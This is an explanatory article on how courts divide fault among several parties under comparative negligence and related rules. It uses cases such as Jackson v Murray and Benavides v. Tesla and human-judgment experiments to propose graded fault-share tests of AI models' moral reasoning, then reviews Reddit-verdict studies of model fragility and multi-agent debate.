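# Dividing blame among several parties as a test of moral reasoning in AI models

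## How the law divides fault, and why that suggests a test

In accident law, comparative fault means that a court decides how much of the fault for an injury belongs to each person who contributed to it, including the injured person, and sets compensation to match. The same exercise can test moral reasoning in AI models. A researcher describes a harm to which several people contributed, asks a model how to divide the fault, and compares its answer with those of people who have judged the case.

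Suppose a woman crosses a busy road at dusk, some way from the marked crossing. Driver B's double-parked van hides her from oncoming traffic. Driver A, speeding and looking at a phone, passes the van and hits her. Her losses come to $100,000. A jury assigns 70 percent of the fault to A, 10 percent to B and 20 percent to the woman. Driver A has no money and no insurance.

The one-word answer to who was at fault is "A", and hardly anyone would call it wrong, but it leaves out the van and where she chose to cross. "Everyone" includes those but omits that A's fault was seven times B's. A court couldn't work out what B owes from either answer, which is why courts in most of the United States want numbers.

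### One accident under several rules

Negligence is failing to take the care a reasonable person would take in the same circumstances. All three people in the accident were negligent. The legal consequences depend on where the accident happened.

The harshest rule is contributory negligence, under which an injured person who was at fault at all recovers nothing. Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* gives the example of a jaywalking pedestrian who gets nothing from the driver who hit them. The woman by the van, who was 20 percent at fault, would likewise lose the whole $100,000, and she would lose the same amount if she were only 1 percent at fault. The rule has exceptions, such as when the driver was grossly negligent or had ample time to avoid the accident after the victim's mistake, but this example assumes that neither applies.

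Comparative negligence instead reduces her compensation by her own share of the fault. At 20 percent, she bears $20,000 of the $100,000 loss and can claim the other $80,000. Under the "pure" version, she can still make a claim however large her share. "Modified" versions bar her claim if her share reaches 50 or 51 percent, depending on the version, so they ordinarily don't affect someone at 20 percent.

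How much of the $80,000 she collects depends on a further rule about who pays when there is more than one wrongdoer. Under several liability, each defendant pays only for their own share of the fault. B owes $10,000 and A owes $70,000, but A cannot pay, so she collects only $10,000. Under joint and several liability, she may collect the whole $80,000 from any one liable defendant, so she collects it from B. B then has a right of contribution, which is a claim against A for A's $70,000 share, but the claim is worthless because A cannot pay. The law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, in its chart *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, last updated June 2026), describes the choice between the rules as one about who carries the risk that a wrongdoer is insolvent. Joint and several liability moves that risk from the victim to the other defendants.

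Some lawmakers split the risk through a reallocation rule, under which the court divides the share that nobody can collect among the remaining parties, including the victim, in proportion to their fault. The woman is 20 percent at fault and B is 10 percent, so she bears two thirds of A's $70,000 and B bears one third. B therefore pays her $10,000 plus $23,333, or $33,333. Leaving A out of the calculation gives the same figure, because B has 10 ÷ (20 + 10), or one third, of the remaining fault and so owes a third of the $100,000.

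| Rule | Victim collects, all of it from B | Loss the victim is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $100,000 |
| Comparative negligence, several liability | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Comparative negligence, uncollectible share reallocated | $33,333 | $66,667 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $80,000 | $20,000 |

Reallocation, the least familiar of these rules, spreads the uncollectible part of the damages over all the parties at fault. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute for states, keeps joint and several liability but softens it through reallocation, as Brewer explains in *Where Is the Principle of Fairness*. Minnesota has a provision in the same terms (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes), and Michigan has enacted one for medical malpractice cases in which the patient was partly at fault (Michigan Legislature).

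A real jury once returned a more lopsided set of numbers than the invented one. In 1971 Aloysia Wood was driving a car at the grand prix attraction at Walt Disney World when her fiancé, Daniel Wood, rammed it from behind. The jury put 14 percent of the fault on her, 85 percent on him and 1 percent on Disney, and assessed her damages at $75,000. The trial court entered judgment against Disney for 86 percent of that, or $64,500. The Florida Supreme Court, in *Walt Disney World Co. v. Wood* (1987), declined to replace joint and several liability with a rule that would have cost Disney $750. (Reallocating Daniel Wood's share, at 14 to 1, would have made it $5,000.)

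The Florida justices had two conflicting lines of authority to consider. The Kansas Supreme Court had seen nothing inherently fair in making a defendant who is 10 percent at fault pay for the entire loss, and reasoned that plaintiffs should take the parties as they find them, rich or poor. The Illinois Supreme Court had reached the opposite conclusion, reasoning that an injury does not become divisible because a jury can assign percentages of fault, and that one defendant's negligence may have been enough by itself to cause all of it. The Illinois court also thought a victim's carelessness was different in kind from a defendant's, because the victim neglected only her own safety while the defendant neglected someone else's.

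The Illinois points concern what a percentage of fault means as well as who pays. If the van had not been there, A might well have seen the woman in time. In that sense B helped to cause the whole accident, yet B is only 10 percent at fault. A fault share compares, at least in large part, how badly people behaved, and it does not also measure how much of the injury each of them caused. The point about victims is more awkward, because if carelessness about oneself and carelessness about others really are different things, placing the woman and the two drivers on a single scale needs some justification. Comparative negligence has to use a single scale anyway, since the victim's share determines how much compensation she loses.

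Florida's legislature eventually took the same approach as Kansas. *Joint and Several Liability in Florida*, an article in the Florida Bar Journal, describes how the state partly abolished joint and several liability in 1986. In 1999 it introduced a sliding scale on which a defendant's exposure for economic losses changed as their share of fault passed 10, 25 and 50 percent. For most negligence claims arising on or after April 26, 2006, only several liability applies.

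### At 49, 50 and 51 percent

Under modified comparative negligence, the legal result changes sharply at a threshold share of fault. In a changed version of the accident, the woman carries about half the fault, a single driver carries the rest, and the driver can pay.

| Victim's fault share | Pure comparative | 50 percent bar | 51 percent bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 percent | $51,000 | $51,000 | $51,000 |
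| 50 percent | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| 51 percent | $49,000 | $0 | $0 |

Each point of fault reduces the victim's compensation by $1,000 in the pure column, but the point that crosses the bar reduces it by fifty times as much. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, calls this a "knife-edge problem" in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026). She also gives the argument for a bar, that at some point people are responsible for their own harm. Many people will share the intuition that someone mostly to blame for an accident should not be able to seek compensation from someone less to blame. That supports drawing a line somewhere, but it does not explain why compensation should drop abruptly there when it could taper.

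Even the cutoff is less definite than the labels suggest. Florida bars recovery by anyone more than 50 percent at fault. The Louisiana Legislature set its bar at fault "equal to or greater than fifty-one percent", so a victim at 50.5 percent would recover in Louisiana but not in Florida. In Michigan, a victim who is mostly at fault loses compensation for pain and suffering but keeps a reduced claim for economic losses.

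With three parties, the harder question is whose fault the court should compare with the victim's. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Comparative Fault; Effect* (2018) lets a victim claim only from someone at least as much at fault as the victim, so the court compares her fault with each defendant's separately. In the original accident, the woman was 20 percent at fault, so she may claim against A, who was 70 percent at fault, but not against B, who was 10 percent at fault. Because A has no money, she receives nothing, the same result as under contributory negligence, which Minnesota's legislature abandoned. In Hawaii or Colorado, courts compare her share with the defendants' combined 80 percent, so she may claim against B as well.

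New York's legislature recently wrote both comparisons into one sentence. In car-injury lawsuits begun on or after May 26, 2026, a victim recovers nothing if their fault is greater than that of the person they are suing "or" greater than the combined fault of everyone they are suing. Ferstendig (2026), in *New York State Law Digest*, applies the wording to a case where a jury finds the victim 35 percent at fault, one defendant 40 percent and another 25 percent. On one reading, the victim can recover from the defendant at 25 percent because the defendants' combined fault is greater than the victim's. On another, the victim cannot, because they are more at fault than that defendant. Ferstendig leaves open whether the victim can recover, even though the jury has already assigned the percentages.

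### From Derby to Los Angeles

Contributory negligence is usually traced to *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), a case about a riding accident. A man in Derby who was repairing his house had put a pole across part of the road. The plaintiff left a pub at eight on an August evening, rode hard through the streets, hit the pole and fell with his horse. A witness said there was still enough light to see the pole from a hundred yards away. The judge told the jury to find for the householder if a rider using ordinary care could have seen and avoided the pole, and the jury did. The King's Bench refused a new trial. Lord Ellenborough held that one person's fault does not excuse another from using ordinary care for himself, and that the plaintiff could win only if the defendant was at fault and the plaintiff had not been careless.

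Nobody in the case asked how much of the fault was the rider's. Sixty years later, in 1869, a California court explained that when both sides were to blame, the negligent defendant went free only because there was "no standard by which the law can measure" what his fault had done. On this account, judges used the all-or-nothing rule because they had no way to express anything in between, not because they had concluded that a slightly careless victim deserves nothing.

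California kept the rule for another century, until its Supreme Court decided *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975). On November 21, 1968, Nga Li turned left across three lanes of oncoming traffic in Los Angeles to reach a service station. A taxi came over the crest of a hill at about 30 miles per hour, went through a yellow light and hit the back of her car. The trial judge found that the taxi's speed was unsafe and that Li had turned when oncoming traffic was dangerously close, so she recovered nothing under the old rule. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment and replaced contributory negligence with pure comparative negligence. It argued mainly that where liability rests on fault, the extent of the fault should govern the extent of the liability. It also gave a practical reason, that juries were already departing from the old rule haphazardly by quietly reducing damages when they were legally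 required to award none.

The court rejected a 50 percent bar, reasoning that it "simply shifts the lottery aspect" of the old rule to a different place. It pointed to Wisconsin, where a threshold had produced a long run of appeals over whether the victim's negligence equalled the defendant's. It also noted that if fault is spread evenly and the court compares drivers one against one, a victim with one third of the fault in a three-car collision recovers nothing, and neither does a victim with one quarter in a four-car collision. The justices conceded that assigning percentages of fault can be perplexing when the facts are hard, and they left trial judges to guide juries in doing so.

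Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States*, updated in June 2026, gives the current tally. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia keep contributory negligence. The District of Columbia also keeps it, except for pedestrians and cyclists, who now come under a 51 percent bar. Ten states use pure comparative negligence, ten have a 50 percent bar and twenty-five have a 51 percent bar. South Dakota allows recovery only if the victim's negligence was slight. Most scholars favoured the pure form when the California court adopted it, but states have recently moved towards thresholds. Florida left the pure group in 2023 and Louisiana at the start of 2026, and New York has partly left it.

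The rules on who pays vary just as much. By the same firm's count, seven states apply joint and several liability in full and fourteen apply several liability alone. The other twenty-nine mix the two, typically by making a defendant liable for the whole sum only above a certain share of fault. If that threshold is above 10 percent, B in the worked accident owes only $10,000. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, sets out five alternative tracks for cases with several wrongdoers and one indivisible harm in its summary of this area, the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*.

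### Finding the shares and fixing the consequences

Although these rules vary, the underlying question of how much each party was at fault is fairly stable. In Minnesota any party can require the judge to ask the jury for separate findings on the amount of the damages and each party's percentage of fault. The court then does the subtraction. To find the shares, the jury judges what each person did and how far it fell short of reasonable care. Deciding what follows from the shares is a policy judgment, which draws on matters unrelated to anyone's conduct at the roadside, such as whether A has insurance. If the accident had happened in California instead of Alabama, the woman's award would be completely different, even though she was just as careless.

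Also, although anyone can compute the award from the shares of fault and the rule, nobody can work out the shares from the award. A victim who gets nothing may have been 1 percent at fault in Alabama or 99 percent at fault in Texas. Similarly, the $64,500 Disney had to pay is a very poor guide to how much the jury blamed it.

In practice, the second judgment sometimes affects the first. The jurors who trimmed damages under the old California rule plainly had the outcome in mind. Louisiana now requires judges to tell jurors what its 51 percent bar does, which gives a juror who pities the victim a reason to assign the victim no more than 50 percent. The law also decides whose fault the jury may count, so each percentage depends on who is included as well as on what happened in the accident. According to Bloomberg Law, some states require jurors to include a driver whom the victim never sued,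 while others forbid it. If the woman sued only B in a state that forbids it, the jury would have to divide 100 percent of the fault between two people whose combined share was 30 percent. Keeping their proportions would give her 67 percent and B 33.

### What a test of an AI model can borrow

An AI model here means a computer program that has learned to answer questions by training on very large amounts of text, and often images. An evaluation is a fixed set of questions, with a way of scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure what a model does. To evaluate how a model assigns blame, researchers need cases, a format for the answers, and an answer key, meaning reference judgments to score the answers against.

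A graded judgment can reveal errors that a single verdict hides. A single verdict names one party or picks one category, such as "A" or "both at fault". A graded judgment says how much blame a party bears, as a level, a rating or a percentage. Suppose one model would divide the fault for the accident as the jury did, with 20 percent to the woman, 70 to A and 10 to B, and another would divide it 48, 50 and 2. The second model assigns the victim nearly as much blame as the speeding driver with the phone, and two more points on her share would bar her from any compensation in Georgia. A test that asks only who was most at fault would mark both models correct and miss whatever went wrong in the second model's reasoning about victims.

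Single verdicts are easy to score, and they don't require fine distinctions that a judge may not be able to make, such as whether B deserves 10 percent of the blame or 15. But they have the same defect as contributory negligence, which had no finer scale and so treated a victim who was 1 percent at fault the same as one who was 99 percent at fault. This matters little when one person did nearly all the wrong, but when three people each did something wrong, a single verdict leaves out most of what is interesting about the case.

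The law separates a party's share of the fault from what that party must pay, and a test can do the same. It can include both "How much of the fault was B's?" and "How much should B pay?", since the answer to either question is weak evidence about the other. If a model answers that B should pay $80,000, it may have assigned B a very large share of the fault, or it may have put B's share at 10 percent and correctly applied joint and several liability. With only the payment question, a researcher can't tell a bad judgment of fault from a good one under an unfamiliar rule. Asking both questions lets the researcher check the payment by arithmetic and use only the share of fault for the moral comparison.

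Courts' numbers, however, cannot be used directly as the answer key for a test of moral reasoning. In Li's case, the California justices explained that by "fault" they meant only negligence in its accepted legal sense. A driver who looks away from the road to help a choking child and one who looks away to read a joke may both be legally negligent, but most people would not blame them equally.

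## How courts set the percentages, and how far they agree

Even a test that asked only about legal fault would need a stable answer key. Courts' percentages could serve as one if different judges and juries gave roughly the same figures for the same conduct. In most lawsuits nobody can check this, because only one jury hears the case. Where a check is possible, mainly in appeals and experiments, there is a good deal of disagreement.

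### The instructions

New Jersey judges instruct jurors with model charge 7.31, which appears in New Jersey Courts' *Comparative Negligence/Fault* (2000); the current version dates from November 2023. Jurors must give each party the percentage that "describes or measures" that party's fault in causing the accident or injury, and the percentages must add up to 100. A party gets a share only if it was negligent and was a proximate cause, meaning a cause connected closely enough to the harm for the law to count it. Judges also tell jurors about the state's 51 percent bar. But the charge gives no factors to help a juror choose between 20 percent and 40 percent.

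Section 8 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Apportionment of Liability* lists factors for assigning percentages of fault. A jury should consider the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether they were aware of the risk or indifferent to it and whether they intended any harm. It should also consider how strongly that conduct is causally connected to the injury. The Institute attaches no weights to these factors, so two jurors can follow the instructions and reach different percentages. In the accident with the double-parked van, driver A surely knew that looking at a phone while speeding was dangerous, whereas B may never have thought about what the van was blocking from view. A juror who cares mostly about awareness will put nearly all the fault on A. Another may give B 25 percent instead of 10 because A could have seen the woman if the van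 had not been there.

The percentages also depend on whether the question asks about the accident or the injuries. Votruba (2020), in *Dividing Responsibility*, gives the example of Beth, who runs a red light and crashes into Anne's car. Anne is not wearing a seat belt, and the impact throws her out of the car. She did nothing to cause the collision but did contribute to her injuries. A juror should give her no share of responsibility for the collision, but might give her 10 or 20 percent for the injuries. The British statute on shared fault refers to responsibility for the damage, not for the accident, and a note for New Jersey judges advises them to draw the same distinction. If a test doesn't specify which it means, some of the disagreement it records will come from people answering different questions.

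### What exactly to compare

Someone who knows all the relevant factors still has to decide what to measure. Edelman (2007) argued in *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?* that there are at least two methods of apportioning fault, which lead to "radically different outcomes". In his view, the right method depends on the nature of the care people should have taken and how that care relates to the expected damage.

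An invented case shows how large the differences can be. A cyclist puts off a $90 brake repair, and a driver puts off replacing a $10 headlight bulb. Each omission adds $200 to the year's expected accident costs, meaning the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Both were negligent in the economist's sense, because each precaution would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. They collide one night, and the cyclist suffers losses of $100,000. The last column assumes pure comparative negligence.

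| What the court compares | Cyclist | Driver | Cyclist's fault share | Cyclist recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the care each left out | $90 | $10 | 90 percent | $10,000 |
| Expected harm each added | $200 | $200 | 50 percent | $50,000 |
| Expected harm added, minus the cost of avoiding it | $110 | $190 | 37 percent | $63,333 |

The 90 percent figure reflects how much more the cyclist should have done. The 37 percent figure reflects the idea that skipping a cheap precaution is less excusable than skipping an expensive one, which is probably closer to what most people mean by blame. The arithmetic is correct in all of these calculations, and the New Jersey charge doesn't rule any of them out.

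The calculation also assumes that the two risks add together, which they often don't. If either good brakes or a working headlight alone would have prevented the collision, each omission helped cause all of the harm, as the double-parked van did, and there is no obvious way to divide that harm by causation.

### One child at 90, 70 and 50 percent

On a January evening in 2004, a 13-year-old girl got off a school minibus on an unlit main road in the north-east of Scotland. She paused at the back corner of the bus, took a step or two into the road and began to run. A car coming the other way at about 50 miles per hour hit and severely injured her. The driver had been able to see the bus, with its hazard lights on, for at least 200 metres but had not slowed down. In court he described the risk of children running out as "not his fault".

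The speed limit was 60 mph, but the trial judge found that a careful driver would have passed the bus at 30 to 40 mph. At that speed the girl would have got across before the car arrived. He also found that she either had not looked or had failed to react sensibly to a car only 30 to 40 metres away. Nobody disputed these findings at the final appeal, the UK Supreme Court's *Jackson (Appellant) v Murray and another (Respondents) (Scotland)* (2015). The case is therefore unusually good evidence of how far judges agree when they weigh the same facts.

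The trial judge put 90 percent of the responsibility on the girl. He called her conduct "reckless folly" and thought her movement into the road was overwhelmingly the greater cause. (Although the statute that applied has "contributory negligence" in its title, it works like pure comparative negligence.)

Three judges of Scotland's appeal court cut her share to 70 percent. They thought the trial judge had given too little weight to her age and to the difficulty of judging a car's speed in poor light. They rejected the word "reckless" because she had been careless but not indifferent to the consequences. They also gave more weight to the driver's conduct. They reasoned that his causal contribution had to be greater than hers because a car is potentially a dangerous weapon, and that she would have escaped if she had had another 1.12 seconds.

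The UK Supreme Court then reduced her share to 50 percent by three votes to two. British judges consider both how blameworthy each party was and the "causative potency" of their conduct, meaning how strongly it contributed to the harm. Lord Reed, for the majority, pointed out that if the driver's causal contribution was greater, the girl's share could be 70 percent only if she was far more to blame than he was. For example, if causation and blame counted equally and her causal share was 50 percent, her share of the blame would have to be 90 percent to produce an average of 70. Lord Reed found it hard to reconcile the view that she was far more to blame with what the appeal judges had written about her age and his driving. He thought the driver was at least as blameworthy as the girl and did at least as much to cause the harm.

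Lord Hodge, dissenting, accepted all of Lord Reed's legal principles. He thought the girl had shown a very high degree of carelessness by running out in front of an approaching car, and that the driver, who was well within the speed limit, had failed to anticipate a foreseeable risk. He might have put her share at two thirds, but he would have kept the 70 percent figure because he considered it reasonable.

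A test that used only the final figure as its answer key would mark an answer of 70 percent as off by 20 points, even though five of the nine judges in the case either chose 70 percent or were willing to let it stand.

### When another court will step in

Lord Reed did not think that more careful judges would have agreed. He wrote that no court can reach a "demonstrably correct" apportionment. Like the Illinois judges, he thought a victim's fault was different in kind from a defendant's, so even precise measurements would not give a court a common measure for the two. He concluded that apportionment is a rough exercise with several legitimate answers, and noted that judges' preference for round figures reflects this.

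An appeal court may therefore change the percentages if the lower court made an identifiable error, such as ignoring something relevant or counting something irrelevant. It may also change them if its own figure differs from the lower court's by more than reasonable disagreement can explain. A later Court of Appeal judgment contains the same test.

Lord Reed reviewed several earlier appeals, and their figures give some idea of what judges have considered too wide a gap.

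| Case | Victim's share at trial | Victim's final share |
|---|---|---|
| *Stapley v Gypsum Mines* (1953) | 50 percent | 80 percent |
| *National Coal Board v England* (1954) | 50 percent | 25 percent |
| *Kerry v Carter* (1969) | 20 percent | 67 percent |
| *Baker v Willoughby* (1970) | 25 percent | 25 percent, after 50 on a first appeal |
| *Eagle v Chambers* (2003) | 60 percent | 40 percent |
| *Jackson v Murray* (2015) | 90 percent | 50 percent, after 70 on a first appeal |

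These cases exaggerate how much judges disagree in general, since Lord Reed was mostly discussing appeals in which someone had changed the figure. But they do indicate how large a disagreement has to be before an appeal court steps in. No court in the table changed a figure by less than 20 points, and the changes usually depended on whether the parties were equally at fault or one was much more at fault than the other. Judges evidently care about which party is more to blame as well as the size of the gap. In *Eagle v Chambers*, Lady Hale, who later joined the majority in the Scottish case, saw a difference in kind between putting a victim at 60 percent and putting her at 40, but thought the difference between 40 and 20 less marked, though it is just as large.

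### A driver and a carmaker

The parties in *Benavides v. Tesla* acted at different times and places, unlike the girl and the driver, who were on the same road at the same moment. A federal jury in Miami had to compare a driver's inattention with a company's decisions about how to design and market his car.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that the driver must keep supervising. McGee dropped his phone, reached down for it, went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

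The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and should have done more to make them pay attention. They also criticised the name "Autopilot", according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been watching the road.

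In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.57 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, but his share still reduced what Tesla owed. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone. Tesla was therefore liable for about 74 percent of the total damages.

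Tesla's share of the fault could also affect the punitive damages. According to Michigan Public (2025), Tesla contends that a pre-trial agreement limits them to three times its own compensatory damages, which would bring its total to about $172 million, while the plaintiffs say the multiple applies to the full compensatory award. Each percentage point of fault now costs Tesla $1.29 million. If Tesla's reading prevailed, each point would cost four times as much, because every dollar of compensatory damages would add three dollars of punitive damages.

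Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, holding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On July 9 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, filed a brief supporting Tesla the same day. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

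One jury set the 33 percent figure and gave no reasons for it, which limits its use in a test, even though it appeals to test builders because it comes from a real dispute about the responsibility of a person and a machine's maker. Judge Bloom had to decide whether the evidence could support the verdict, and a verdict of 20 or 45 percent might also have stood. The jurors also heard evidence about Tesla's handling of the crash data and about Elon Musk's predictions for self-driving cars, which Tesla says prejudiced them. A model given a two-paragraph summary of the crash would be judging a different case from the one the jury heard.

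### What moves an individual's figure

Experiments can give the same case to many people, which courts almost never do. Votruba recruited 210 adults in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They read about Rick, who is speeding on a wet, foggy road early in the morning when he hits a city bus that has run out of gas and is still partly blocking the way. Participants divided 100 percent of the responsibility among Rick's driving, the road and weather, the bus, luck and anything else.

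The main results cover the 165 people who judged Rick negligent. On average they gave him 63 percent, but their answers ranged from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 27 points. About 58 percent of them gave him more than half, 16 percent exactly half and 26 percent less than half. Their answers varied this much even though the story was only five sentences long, its facts were undisputed, and the results left out people who thought Rick was not negligent at all, who might have disagreed most.

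Some of the spread came from letting participants blame things such as the fog, whereas a New Jersey jury can assign fault only to people and organisations. The bus received 17 percent of the blame on average. If the weather, luck and "other" were dropped and the averages rescaled, Rick would receive 79 percent and the bus 21.

Votruba suspected that personality also played a part. Some people tend to explain behaviour by character, and see a speeding driver as reckless, while others look to circumstances, and wonder if he is late for work. Psychologists call these explanations dispositional and situational. Votruba measured both tendencies with six statements that participants rated from 1 to 7. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the dispositional statements gave Rick about 4 points more, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on the situational ones gave him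 about 5 points less.

These effects were in the direction Votruba had predicted, but together they explained only 6 percent of the variation between participants. Earlier studies that Votruba reviews found that Chinese participants gave more weight to circumstances than Americans did in explaining two mass murders, and that people of lower social class also gave circumstances more weight, in both the United States and Russia. If the people who write an answer key all come from one country or one profession, they could shift it by a few points without anyone noticing.

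Rounding had a stronger and simpler effect. Nearly four fifths of the 165 people chose a multiple of ten, and all but six of the rest chose a multiple of five. Human raters on this scale were in effect choosing among eleven answers, with a few halfway points, so their answers almost never make a distinction as fine as the one between 62 and 65 percent in a model's answer.

Votruba also told participants to assume several liability and asked how much of $100,000 in damages Rick should pay. If they had applied the rule exactly, each extra percentage point of responsibility they assigned him would have added $1,000 to his payment. It added about $643. The average payment, $65,513, was close to what the average share implied, but a participant's payment figure was a poor predictor of the share of fault that participant assigned.

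The severity of the injury may also influence people, although Votruba kept the crash the same for everyone. In Elaine Walster's *Assignment of Responsibility for an Accident* (1966), participants judged a man whose parked car had rolled down a hill. They held him more responsible when the consequences were worse, though his behavior was the same. Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success, and Walster's participants rated one man rather than dividing fault among several people, so the experiment is only tentative evidence about how people divide fault.

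The effect is still worth looking for, because courts already account for the severity of an injury in the size of the damages, and a defendant whose fault share also rises with the injury pays for it twice. British judges do, however, treat the danger of the conduct as part of blame, so they consider the harm a speeding car could do, whatever harm it actually did. A test can separate severity from danger by changing the injury from a broken wrist to a death, keeping everyone's conduct the same, and checking whether the shares change.

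### How wide a band to allow

A single person's answer would make a very poor answer key, since anything from 37 to 90 percent was within one standard deviation of the average in Votruba's experiment. Averaging several answers helps a great deal. If twelve people answered independently with the same spread, their average would have a standard deviation of 27 ÷ √12, or about 8 points, and roughly 95 percent of such averages would fall within 15 points of the true mean. Real jurors deliberate, which might narrow their differences or let one confident person sway the others. Judges seem to tolerate gaps of less than about 20 points.

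A band of about 15 points on either side of a well-founded reference figure is therefore reasonable for a two-party case in which both parties carry a substantial share of the blame. In the Scottish case, a band centred on 60 percent would run from 45 to 75. It would include the final figure of 50, Lord Hodge's two thirds and the first appeal court's 70, but exclude the trial judge's 90, which all eight reviewing judges considered too high.

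The same band would be too wide for a minor party. Around driver B's 10 percent, it would accept 0, which would mean the double-parked van did not matter, and 25, which is more than double the jury's figure. Five points either way would be better, and anything narrower would require more precision than people who answer in fives and tens can give. The order of the parties should be checked separately, but only where the reference shares are far apart. A model that gives the speeding driver less of the fault than B has made a mistake, even if its numbers are close on average. But it should not be marked wrong for giving the Scottish girl slightly more of the fault than the driver in her case, because Lord Hodge also put more of the blame on her.

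## Tests that ask for one verdict: Reddit disputes and failed teams of AI agents

Many researchers have models answer with a label instead of a number, so their tests need no tolerance band. Some ask models to judge personal disputes from Reddit. Others ask models to find the culprit when a team of AI agents fails at a task. Both kinds of test have produced useful results, but they work less well when several parties share the fault.

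### Five labels for a quarrel

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a conflict they were part of, and strangers judge who was in the wrong using five labels.

| Label | Stands for | Who was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the Asshole | The narrator |
| NTA | Not the Asshole | The other party |
| ESH | Everyone Sucks Here | Everyone involved |
| NAH | No Assholes Here | No one |
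| INFO | More information needed | The commenter can't tell yet |

Test builders like the forum because its conflicts are real and messy, and each one comes with human verdicts. The labels allow for shared fault and for no fault at all, but they don't show how much of the fault belongs to each party.

If two housemates have each left dirty dishes for the other for a month, most people would divide the fault about evenly. But if one secretly sells the other's bicycle, and the owner responds by insulting the seller in front of his parents, someone might put 90 percent of the fault on the seller and 10 percent on the owner. ESH fits both disputes, so a test built on these labels would mark a model correct for answering ESH to the second, even if it chose that answer because it weighed the insult as heavily as the theft.

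The opposite problem occurs when commenters who agree about the facts choose different labels. One who thinks 10 percent of the blame is too little to mention will blame only the seller, while another will choose ESH. They disagree about when a small fault deserves a mention, but their labels make it look as if they disagree about who was wrong.

### Changing the wording and the instructions

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how stable models' verdicts are by having a model rewrite 2,939 forum posts from early 2025 without changing the underlying conflict. Some rewrites made trivial edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather. Others retold the post as a first-person account without the forum's jargon or as a third-person story about "the main person". The rest added a short remark meant to sway the judge,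 for example that everyone the narrator had asked took the narrator's side. Four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged the posts, producing about 129,000 verdicts on the rewritten versions.

Trivial edits changed 7.5 percent of the verdicts, which is no more than noise, since the models gave inconsistent answers to 4 to 13 percent of the unchanged posts when the researchers asked again. The persuasive remarks changed 10.8 percent. Rewriting the narration changed 24.3 percent, even though two human reviewers thought that every rewrite in a sample of 100 preserved the core conflict.

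One post came from a man who had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often makes her anxious. Three of the four models found no one at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four models blamed him alone.

The verdicts depended on the instructions as well as the story. On a sample of the original posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict, rather than after, changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where developers put a model's standing instructions, changed 22.5 percent. When the researchers sent only the post, without asking for a verdict, the share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent, and many answers gave practical advice without taking a side. Models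 that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

All these figures count how often a label changed, not how far the judgment moved. A label has a cutoff, much like the 50 percent bar in negligence law. Suppose a model blames the narrator whenever the narrator's share of fault passes 50 percent. A rewrite that moves the share from 49 to 51 percent changes the verdict, while one that moves it from 55 to 85 percent does not. A flip rate of 24 percent could therefore mean that narration strongly affects the models, or that many of the disputes were close to a cutoff.

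There is some evidence that close cases account for much of this instability. Verdicts changed most on posts where a model had already given varying answers to the unchanged text, and where the original verdict blamed no one or everyone. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report flip rates of 54 percent for "no one at fault" and 51 percent for "all at fault", against 30 percent for verdicts that blamed only the narrator and 9 percent for those that blamed only the other party. (Elsewhere they give 30 percent for "no one at fault", so the ranking is safer to rely on than the exact rates.) The labels are therefore least dependable for shared fault, where knowing each party's share of the blame would be most informative.

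### Agreement, probability and certainty

Labels also make agreement between models hard to interpret. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models debate 1,000 posts on which human commenters had disagreed most. Each model gave a verdict and an explanation. If their verdicts differed, each model read the other's answer and could revise its own, for up to four rounds.

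When the models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1 percent of its debates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6 percent of those with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the other two models changed theirs in 28 to 41 percent of debates. But when the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 deferred readily to the other model. Nearly 90 percent of its debates with Claude ended in agreement in the first round if Claude answered first, compared with only about 40 percent if GPT-4.1 did.

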